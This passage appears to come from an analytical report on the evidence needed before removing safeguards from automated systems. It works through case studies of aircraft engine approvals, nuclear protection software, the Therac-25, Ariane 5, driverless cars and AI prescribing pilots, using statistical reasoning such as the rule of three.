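Boeing's next aircraft, the redesigned 737, went through a similar programme without the 1,000 flights, and the FAA agreed to consider it after 15,000 engine-hours in service. The fleet reached that total in April 1998 with no shutdowns. The first shutdown came on 9 May, before the FAA had finished its assessment, and five more followed by the end of July. The shutdown rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 hours, well above even the limit for 120 minutes. By the rule of three, 15,000 hours without a shutdown had shown only that the rate was probably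 below 0.2 per 1,000 hours, which did not rule out a rate of 0.085.

The FAA finally approved the aircraft for 120 minutes about a year after it entered service, when the fleet had flown over 300,000 engine-hours. The fleet was growing so fast that new failures appeared before Boeing and the engine maker could correct the known ones. Corrections had kept up with failures in the smaller 777 fleet. Prompt reporting is therefore worth less when a product spreads quickly, because a flaw can do more damage before it is fixed.

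The Federal Register review concluded that a test programme without significant failures does not by itself assure a suitable design. The FAA still kept early approval, relying on the reporting system to catch what testing missed. It required inspection of the tested engines and replaced the 1,000 flights with a demonstration that the aircraft could handle long flights and diversions. Only 91 flights in each earlier programme had lasted two hours or more, so the old test had included few of the long flights that mattered most. For a later version, the 777-300ER, Boeing (2003) reported 38 test flights totalling 267 hours.

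Current rules still include a route that combines 15,000 engine-hours of service with most of the requirements for early approval. That is too few hours to establish much about the shutdown rate, so the route is defensible only because the FAA can withdraw the approval. The 777 shows that design and test evidence can justify relaxing a safeguard before any operational evidence exists, provided that the regulator keeps watching and can act on what it finds.

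### A backup for the software that shuts down a reactor

A reactor's protection system monitors conditions such as pressure and temperature, and shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling if they go outside their limits. The system has several redundant channels, but digital channels that run the same software are vulnerable to common-cause failure.

A 1993 NRC policy required applicants to assume such a failure during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse backup, meaning another way to perform that function that was unlikely to fail for the same reason. This requirement applied however good the software was. In August 2022, the NRC's staff asked the commissioners in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) to let some plants omit the automatic backup even for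 highly safety-significant systems. The staff argued that design processes and methods for assessing risk had matured.

The NRC's commissioners approved the change with edits on 25 May 2023 (*SRM-SECY-22-0076*, 2023). Veil's *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023) gave staff the resulting text, which keeps the old route and adds a "risk-informed" one. An applicant still has to analyse every common-cause failure it can postulate. It must then show that the plant can reasonably prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the failure adds little risk. The greater the risk, the stronger the technical justification has to be. If the applicant cannot show this for a significant failure, the plant must have the diverse backup.

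The staff expect applicants to calculate the added risk with a bounding assessment, which uses a deliberately pessimistic probability that the software fails. Imagine that a certain pipe breaks once in 10,000 years. Without the protection system, operators using other equipment would fail to prevent core damage in one case out of 200. The applicant assumes that the software fails every time the pipe breaks. Core damage from this cause then happens once in

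10,000 × 200 = 2 million years.

NRC guidance generally treats an increase of less than one in a million per year as very small, so the applicant could argue that this event needs no automatic backup. If the pipe broke once in ten years, the same assumption would give core damage once in 2,000 years, and the plant would need the backup.

In the second case the applicant cannot rely on the claim that careful design makes the software fail only once in 10,000 demands. Dorman explains that there is too little experience to establish confidence in such probabilities, so the staff cannot approve a quantitative case based on them for the most important systems. Littlewood and Strigini identified the same difficulty in 1993. The NRC responds by relaxing the safeguard only where the plant would be safe enough even if the claims about the software were wrong.

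The calculation still depends on a model of the plant and, in the example, heavily on the operators. They could not act if their displays and switches failed along with the protection software, so the policy requires independent displays and manual controls in the main control room. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wanted this requirement to depend on risk as well. The staff called that impractical, but the commissioners let applicants propose a different approach if the plant's design is comparably safe.

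Restoring the safeguard is harder at a nuclear plant than for an airliner. Adding a backup to a finished plant means new equipment and probably a shutdown, and the NRC's "backfit" rule generally requires the agency to justify the cost of new requirements unless the plant needs them for adequate protection. The policy also sets no failure rate at which the NRC would withdraw an approval. A plant without the backup therefore depends more on the original analysis being right than an airline does when it flies further from an airport.

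### The interlocks missing from the Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either an electron beam or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, and if the target was out of place, the beam could reach the patient directly. The older Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented dangerous settings. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, chose to leave out some of these protections and rely more on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine massively overdosed six people, some of whom died.

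AECL's confidence rested partly on the earlier machines, some of whose software it had reused. It also had a 1983 safety analysis, which left out any software errors that remained after testing. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number. An AECL representative later told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would, by the rule of three, have supported an upper limit of only about one failure per 900 hours.

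The evidence from the Therac-20 was more seriously flawed, because that machine's interlocks had been working the whole time. One fatal fault in the Therac-25 could occur when an operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was setting its magnets. Part of the software could miss the change, and the machine could then fire the strong beam with no target in the way. This happened to two patients in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986.

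A physicist in Chicago then found the same fault in his centre's Therac-20. Whenever new students used the machine, its fuses blew and its circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, then the trouble would disappear for months. He worked out that the students were triggering the software fault by making and correcting unusual typing mistakes. The Therac-20's protective circuits stopped the beam every time, so the fault that had killed patients on the Therac-25 was only a nuisance here.

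Each blown fuse on the Therac-20 in effect recorded an intervention by its hardware interlocks. Investigating those fuses before AECL designed the Therac-25 could have shown what the software would do without the interlocks. The Therac-20's lack of injuries was misleading for the same reason as the clean record of a robot that relies on a safety filter, because in both cases the safeguard was preventing harm, although nobody had trained the Therac software. Uber took a related risk when it disabled the factory-fitted emergency braking on its test cars before the fatal crash of 2018.

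AECL made the decision itself, and outsiders know little about how the company reached it. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was no official investigation, so only partial information about the software's development and quality control is available.

AECL was slow to reverse the decision because it misidentified the cause. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch, modified the hardware and claimed that the machine was now safer by at least five orders of magnitude. Another patient received an overdose in Yakima, Washington, that December. The US and Canadian authorities did not tell users to stop routine treatment until February 1987, about 20 months after the first accident. The eventual corrections included an independent hardware circuit to cut off the beam, which restored some of the hardware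 protection that AECL had left out.

A hardware backup does not help if the software it is meant to guard against also controls it. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on the accidents, Leveson warns that the hardware backups that survive are often under software control. An engineer who counts such a backup as independent repeats AECL's mistake in a less visible form.

### Ariane 5 and the number that could not overflow

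Ariane 5 had two identical units for measuring its movement, one active and one on standby. Their software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. It converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. A few extra instructions can catch too large a value before it causes an error. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that engineers had identified seven variables at risk and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

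That reasoning was sound for the horizontal velocity value only on Ariane 4's trajectory. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity about five times as fast. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket behaved normally for 36 seconds, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). Then the value overflowed, and both units failed at almost the same time. The rocket veered off course and broke up at an altitude of about 3,700 metres.

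The calculation that failed had no purpose by then. It aligned the units before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this, but the project kept the function so that the software would match Ariane 4's, presumably because people thought it unwise to change working software.

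Another safeguard turned a harmless error into the loss of the rocket. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error so that the standby unit could take over. This suits a random hardware fault, but the standby unit was running the same software on the same flight and had already shut down. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to one side.

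The protection had never been there on Ariane 5, so nobody had to approve removing it. The Inquiry Board found that project partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided which variables to protect. They had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the units, so the supplier had no reason under those requirements to recheck the old argument. Tests of the complete system might still have exposed the error, but they used simulated output instead of the real units.

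Engineers could have reversed the decision before launch by adding a few instructions or switching off an unnecessary function, but there was no time to intervene in flight. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software on the ground with the flight's actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way. The project had the planned trajectory before launch, and simulating it would very probably have produced the same failure.

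## Taking the safety driver out of self-driving cars

Engineers could have simulated Ariane 5's planned trajectory before launch, but nobody can list everything a car will encounter in city traffic. Companies developing self-driving cars therefore start with a safety driver, a person who watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. The safety driver is both the runtime monitor and the backup controller. Several companies have since removed the safety driver, and some regulators have published what a company must show before it does so.

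People are poor at this kind of monitoring, and they tend to get worse as the software improves. A driver who has to correct the car every few minutes stays alert, but one who hasn't had to for weeks may stop paying attention. This helps the case for removing the safety driver, because one who rarely reacts in time offers little protection. It also means a company cannot count on the safety driver to make up for other safeguards it has switched off.

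### The Uber crash of 2018

Uber relied on the safety driver. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

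The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response by one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried about false alarms, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. The operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

Two other safeguards were missing. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times, varying how the woman moved. The emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of the simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one a few months before the crash.

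The delay, the disabled braking and the smaller crew were acceptable only if the remaining operator was watching the road. Uber had not established this, so its evidence did not show how the system performed without the safeguards it had removed, and the first premise of the argument for removal failed. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, so Uber could have checked, but the NTSB found that managers seldom looked at the recordings. The fifth premise therefore failed too, since nobody was in a position to notice the mistake. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and kept Volvo's braking active while its own software drove, so the radar interference had evidently been solvable.

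### California's three permits

California has required a permit for testing with a safety driver since September 2014, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could issue permits for driverless cars from April 2018, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. The DMV finalised stricter rules on 28 April 2026, Inside Global Tech reports. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the first two permits for a driverless service, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the third.

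| Permit | Driving required first | Records the company must submit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Tests in controlled conditions that imitate the operating domain | Drivers' qualifications and training |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles on public roads with a safety driver | System failures that made the driver take over, crashes, hard braking |
| Commercial deployment | 50,000 miles on public roads without one | Crashes, hard braking, cars stuck in traffic |

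Each application also needs a safety case arguing that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk". The safety case must cover "artificial intelligence safety", which the rules do not define. For vehicles over 10,000 pounds, each 50,000-mile requirement rises to 500,000 miles, of which up to 400,000 may be driven outside California. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

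The required mileage is weak statistical evidence. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the car probably crashes less than once in 17,000 miles. American drivers have a reported crash about once in 526,000 miles, so a car that crashed 30 times as often could plausibly pass. The rules also don't require the miles to be free of crashes. The mileage can expose gross faults, but the justification for removing the safety driver has to come from the safety case and the records.

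The list of takeovers is the most useful of these records because it shows where the safety driver was masking the software's failures. A company may not leave out a takeover just because its simulations predict no crash. However, the rules define a reportable failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. Under a narrow reading, a company would not have to report cases where the driver corrected a bad decision by software that was working as designed. A regulator needs to know about those corrections before the driver is removed.

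A company needs a modified permit, and another 25,000 miles of testing with a driver, before it may test driverless cars in new areas, on new types of road or at speeds more than 15 miles an hour higher. New software is not on this list, though developers update it often and each update could change how the car behaves. The fourth premise, that the system will not change, therefore depends on the company's own checks.

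California takes the fifth premise more seriously. The DMV can shrink a fleet, limit its hours or order a test driver back into the car, and it must act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. A company testing driverless cars must also keep its permit for testing with a driver, which makes it easier to return to using one. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds restrictions based on speed and weather to the limits the department can impose.

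### Britain and the United Nations

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a car with a safety driver doesn't qualify. The safety principles used to authorise cars must aim to make them at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, but the Act sets no minimum test mileage. This standard is higher than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A company remains responsible for how an authorised car drives and commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the regulator.

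The British government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027. Before that, it planned to open a permit scheme for small commercial passenger services in spring 2026.

A UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. New UN regulations take at least six months to come into force, so this one could not apply before the end of 2026. The draft relies on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after approval. An older UN regulation allows cars to keep their lane by themselves on motorways but requires a driver who can take over when the car signals.

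### The 275-million-mile calculation

Mileage alone could justify removing the driver only if there were far more of it than California requires. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how much, with the same reasoning as the rule of three. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer, though less for injuries and crashes, which are more common:

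| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The test in the last row would detect a real 20% improvement four times out of five. It requires 11 billion miles of driving, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years.

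*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions use a normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is correct but makes little difference here. The 11 billion mile estimate does use the normal distribution, but a test that long would include about 99 deaths, enough for the approximation to work well. The 275 million mile figure doesn't depend on it. When there are too few deaths for the approximation to be accurate, it can underestimate the miles needed. For cars that are 80% safer than human drivers, the formula behind the last row gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million needed even with no deaths.

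A better reply is that mileage need not be the only evidence. In an email exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote the 1993 paper on testing critical software, defended the conclusion on the explicit condition that miles without an accident are the only evidence. He also noted that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes.

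Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has come closest to driving the required miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites the company's figures of 170.7 million driverless miles by December 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the crash still counts because the national death rate includes crashes regardless of fault. One death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Waymo has also changed its cars and software over time, so the same system did not drive all those miles.

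### How companies argue from fewer miles

#### Simulating what the driver prevented

When a safety driver takes over, the company can replay the situation in simulation and see what the car would have done alone. Waymo published results from this method in October 2020, when it opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public. Its cars had driven 6.1 million miles there with safety drivers in 2019, and 65,000 miles without them by September 2020. They had been in 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations showed 29 more that the safety drivers had probably prevented.

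This is the closest thing in traffic to testing a robot with its filter off, and it addresses the first premise directly. Counting only the 18 actual contacts would have missed more than half the total. But the method depends on how accurately it models other road users. If a simulated cyclist brakes in time when a real one would not have, the simulation may show a near miss instead of a collision.

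Companies can also simulate rare crashes that their own cars have never been in. In 2021, Waymo's researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results support the claim that the cars would prevent many deaths caused by people, but human crashes don't include mistakes that only a computer would make.

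A simulator can also estimate a crash rate from ordinary traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated drives in which Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles. The paper compares this with a human crash rate about 2,000 times lower. A company that got this result would know not to remove the safety driver. A low crash rate would have been harder to interpret, because the simulator gave the software perfect information about its surroundings and so left out any mistakes a camera or radar might cause.

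#### Less severe crashes

Another shortcut, based on Kalra and Paddock's table, is to infer a fall in deaths from a fall in injuries. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company can measure its injury rate within a few million miles. This assumes that injuries and deaths stay in roughly the same proportion. If a car had 80% fewer injury crashes, but each was five times as likely to kill, the number of deaths would not change.

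*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) suggests that ratios from human crashes may not apply to driverless ones, because the two groups have different mixes of crash types. The paper compares these mixes, rather than crash rates, using reports that companies had to file with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. Intersection crashes, for example, make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This difference is encouraging, since collisions between crossing cars are often severe.

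#### The safety case

A safety case combines such results with evidence that mileage cannot provide, such as what happens when a sensor or the steering fails. It can also limit the claim, so a company that wants to drive at up to 35 miles an hour in one city does not have to show that its cars are safe on every American road. However, the company chooses and arranges the evidence itself, so the case's reliability depends heavily on whether someone competent and independent examines it. California's rules allow the DMV to consult outside experts but do not require it to.

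### Waymo's record without a driver

Once the cars run without safety drivers, the company can measure how safe they are on their own instead of inferring it. A 2025 study by Waymo's researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* compared the cars with human drivers, using data from 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag inflated, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The rate for the last group was 85% lower.

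The study also divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with injuries (plausible range 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%). They had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo's cars were not significantly worse in any of the 11 types. An earlier study of 7.1 million miles had found 80% fewer crashes with injuries, so the advantage persisted as the fleet grew.

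The human benchmark came from police reports and estimates of miles driven by ordinary cars in the same areas, excluding freeways. The researchers adjusted it because people do not report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones. This adjustment favours Waymo, but it can't explain reductions this large. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate of underreporting that would raise the national injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles. If a correction of that size were removed, an 80% reduction would still be 73%.

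Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The second comparison matters because having newer cars could have explained part of Waymo's advantage over the average driver.

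Despite its limits, the 56.7-million-mile study is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer without a driver than ordinary cars are with one, at least on the streets studied. Waymo's employees wrote the study, which covers too few miles to conclude much about deaths and excludes freeways, where Waymo began carrying the public in November 2025. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, such as repeatedly driving past stopped school buses, which led Waymo to recall its software in December 2025. Waymo could collect this evidence only after it had removed the safety driver, so the evidence supports keeping the driver out and expanding the service better than it supports the original decision.

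### Tesla's withdrawal of its monitors

Tesla published much less before it took the same step. In June 2025 it opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with about a dozen cars, each with a human monitor in the front seat (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic*, 2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, was already asking about apparent traffic violations that week. In January 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in a few cars with no monitor inside, alongside the monitored cars, and said it would raise the unmonitored share over time. This was a kind of staged removal, but Tesla did not publish the results required at each stage.

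Most of the evidence Tesla did publish concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance software in its customers' cars. Tesla says that cars using it have about one-ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. But those cars have a person at the wheel who must be ready to take over, so their record doesn't show how the software would do alone, just as a robot's record with its filter on doesn't show how it would do without the filter.

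Supervised cars and robotaxis also drive on a different mix of roads. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, notes that 42% of the miles in Tesla's October 2026 report were off the highway, up from 36% a year earlier, while a robotaxi spends most of its time on city streets. Motorhead, a critic of the company, also argues that crashes of both supervised cars and robotaxis have recently grown faster than their mileage. Motorhead counts 414 off-highway crashes with inflated airbags from January to September 2026, almost three times as many as a year before. Such counts can rise because more people use the software, so the argument depends on mileage, part of which Tesla's critics have to estimate. If Tesla published crashes and miles for the cars without monitors, next to a matching human benchmark, outsiders could determine whether those cars are safer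 than human drivers.

Texas did not require a permit when Tesla withdrew the monitors, although a 2025 law has since introduced a state authorisation. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale either. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal standards, and the agency can investigate afterwards. It opened an investigation on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens an inquiry into whether Tesla's certification of about 1,000 vehicles relied on a judgement that some standards do not apply to such a car. The next day the agency was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the rollout, according to Stanciuc's *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (2026).

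The inquiry concerns the car's equipment and certification, so it may never examine whether Tesla had enough evidence to remove its monitors. The Cybercab's missing controls also make that decision harder to reverse. If the software in a Waymo or an ordinary Tesla turns out to be unsafe, the company can put a driver back behind the wheel. An employee in a Cybercab could at most press a stop button, so Tesla might have to take the cars off the road.

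### The safeguards that remain

People still monitor driverless cars remotely. California distinguishes remote drivers, who can steer and brake, from remote assistants, who only give the car information or a new goal. Companies must describe the connection delay and explain what the car does if the connection fails. For passenger cars, staff must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Motorhead found five interventions by remote operators in Tesla's crash reports and questions whether Tesla's robotaxis really drive themselves.

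Remote help replaces only part of what a safety driver does. A car usually requests help when its software detects that it is stuck or uncertain. Uber's software detected no such problem until 1.2 seconds before impact, which would have left a remote assistant no time to understand the scene. Remote help can also fail for many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from a person. So many requests arrived at once that responses were delayed, and some cars blocked traffic.

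Independent collision avoidance is a closer substitute for the safety driver because it can act within a fraction of a second. Waymo describes a backup system that scans the road immediately around the car and brakes if the main software misses something. Volvo's emergency braking could have done the same job in Tempe. How much protection a backup adds depends on whether it shares sensors or software with the main system.

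Without a safety driver, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong, and the attempt can also do harm. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because its software had not detected that she was underneath. A safety driver would probably have known to stay still. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, and the company returned to public roads in 2024 with people behind the wheel.

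## Taking the doctor out of automated diagnosis and prescribing

Researchers can measure how well a program diagnoses without a doctor before any patient depends on it. They record the program's diagnosis, compare it with a more reliable one, and treat the patient according to the more reliable one. Self-driving cars are harder to test because a company can only observe how they drive alone by letting them do it.

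### The first diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for this damage in photographs. It was the first AI that the agency allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician also reading the image. If it finds more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise it recommends another screening in 12 months.

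*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind this decision. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff photographed the participants' eyes after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and specialists at an independent centre graded those without seeing the program's results.

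The researchers had set targets in advance for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the program detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the program clears.

| Measure | Target | Result | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The percentages include a small correction because the trial recruited extra high-risk patients. In raw numbers, the program found 173 of 198 people with the disease and missed 25. The range for sensitivity extends below the 85% target, so the true figure could be lower than the target.

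Missing one case in eight is tolerable here mainly because the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient returns in a year. Fewer than 2% of patients with the disease would be missed two years in a row if the misses were independent, but the true figure is probably higher because the program may fail on the same eye again. Many people with diabetes also skip their specialist eye exams, and without the program they might not be checked at all.

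The trial was much better evidence than a test on archived photographs, because a prospective trial tests the camera, the staff and the program together, under the conditions in which clinics will use them. In 2016, Abràmoff and other colleagues had tested an earlier version on a public collection of images and reported a sensitivity of 96.8%. That version missed 3.2% of cases, while the share missed in the trial's clinics was 12.8%, four times as high. Some of the gap may come from the trial's stricter grading, but archived collections also tend to contain better photographs than a busy clinic produces. When Google tried its own retina program in Thai clinics, the program rejected 21% of the images as too poor to grade, according to Beede and colleagues (2020) in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

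The FDA kept its authorisation close to what the trial had tested. The authorisation covered only adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only one model of camera. People with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, or with previous laser treatment or eye surgery, still needed a specialist.

### Updates that need no new review

The developers had also locked the algorithm before the trial, so the results applied to the version that clinics would receive. However, a locked program cannot improve, and a full review of every update would be slow. The FDA addresses this with predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The agency explains these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, first issued in final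 form in December 2024.

The manufacturer submits the plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if each update passes the tests.

Suppose the maker of a retina program wants to support a second camera. Its plan might require testing the update on 500 new patients, photographed with both cameras, and meeting the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. The company would not release an update that missed either target. The test data have to be fresh, because a company that keeps trying will eventually pass by luck. If an inadequate update has a 5% chance of passing, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of at least one pass.

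Changes under such a plan must keep the device within its intended use. Turning a program that advises a doctor into one that acts alone would ordinarily change that use, so a company could not remove the doctor this way. The plan can still keep the fourth premise of the argument for removal, that the system will not change, from failing with every update.

### Utah's staged pilots

In Utah, by contrast, most of the evidence comes from real patients while the doctor is being removed. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can join with the relevant regulator to waive state rules for a company for up to 12 months, with extensions. Three of its agreements let an AI issue prescriptions in stages. Doctronic renews existing prescriptions from a list of about 190 drugs, Legion Health renews psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health diagnoses acne and prescribes creams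 for it.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each prescription | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% each month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No number set | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

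Doctronic's terms come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The office also published Legion's thresholds. Nolla's stages come from a Becker's Hospital Review report, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

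Other accounts of the Nolla pilot differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a second stage with 500 patients and daily reviews. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that two physicians must independently approve each early prescription. It also says the company must meet the 95% threshold over "hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients. The AI must also have missed no "hard stops" in those cases, meaning conditions such as pregnancy that require it to block the prescription or call in a doctor.

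Agreement rates treat all disagreements alike, so Legion could pass its first stage with four disagreements out of 250 even if one would have killed a patient. Nolla's rule on hard stops is better because it singles out the dangerous errors. But if only three of the first 100 patients have a hard stop, a system that misses more than half of hard stops could still catch all three by luck. Nolla should therefore also test the hard stops with invented patients.

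Removing the doctor is easy to reverse in these pilots. Either side can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason. The company behind Nolla must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and physician review of every prescription then resumes immediately. This is a strong form of the fifth premise, but it works only if somebody connects the harm to the prescription.

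### What 100 and 500 patients can show

If 100 patients pass without a serious error, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is below about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit is 0.6%. An AI that makes a serious error in one of every 200 patients on average has a 61% chance of making none in the first 100 and an 8% chance of making none in all 500.

If the true rate of serious errors were 3%, the 400 patients in Nolla's second stage would suffer about 12, and a physician would see each one only afterwards. If the rate were 0.6%, the next 10,000 patients would suffer 60, and a 10% sample would include about six of them. Reviewing a sample can therefore reveal that a system has a problem, but it does not protect most of the patients affected.

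These limits are acceptable for acne creams. Nolla's AI can choose only from approved treatments such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and it may not treat minors, severe acne, or anyone pregnant or breastfeeding. A poorly chosen cream will usually irritate the skin or do nothing, and the patient can stop using it. The pilot's safety comes more from these restrictions than from the 500 patients. EASA takes the same approach to neural networks in aircraft, starting with uses where a failure does limited harm.

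The same numbers would be far too small for blood thinners, and Doctronic's original list included two, apixaban and rivaroxaban. Renewing either drug for a patient who has developed a stomach ulcer can cause serious bleeding, while wrongly refusing to renew it can lead to a stroke. If a regulator wanted no more than one serious error in 10,000 renewals, it would need 30,000 renewals without a serious error.

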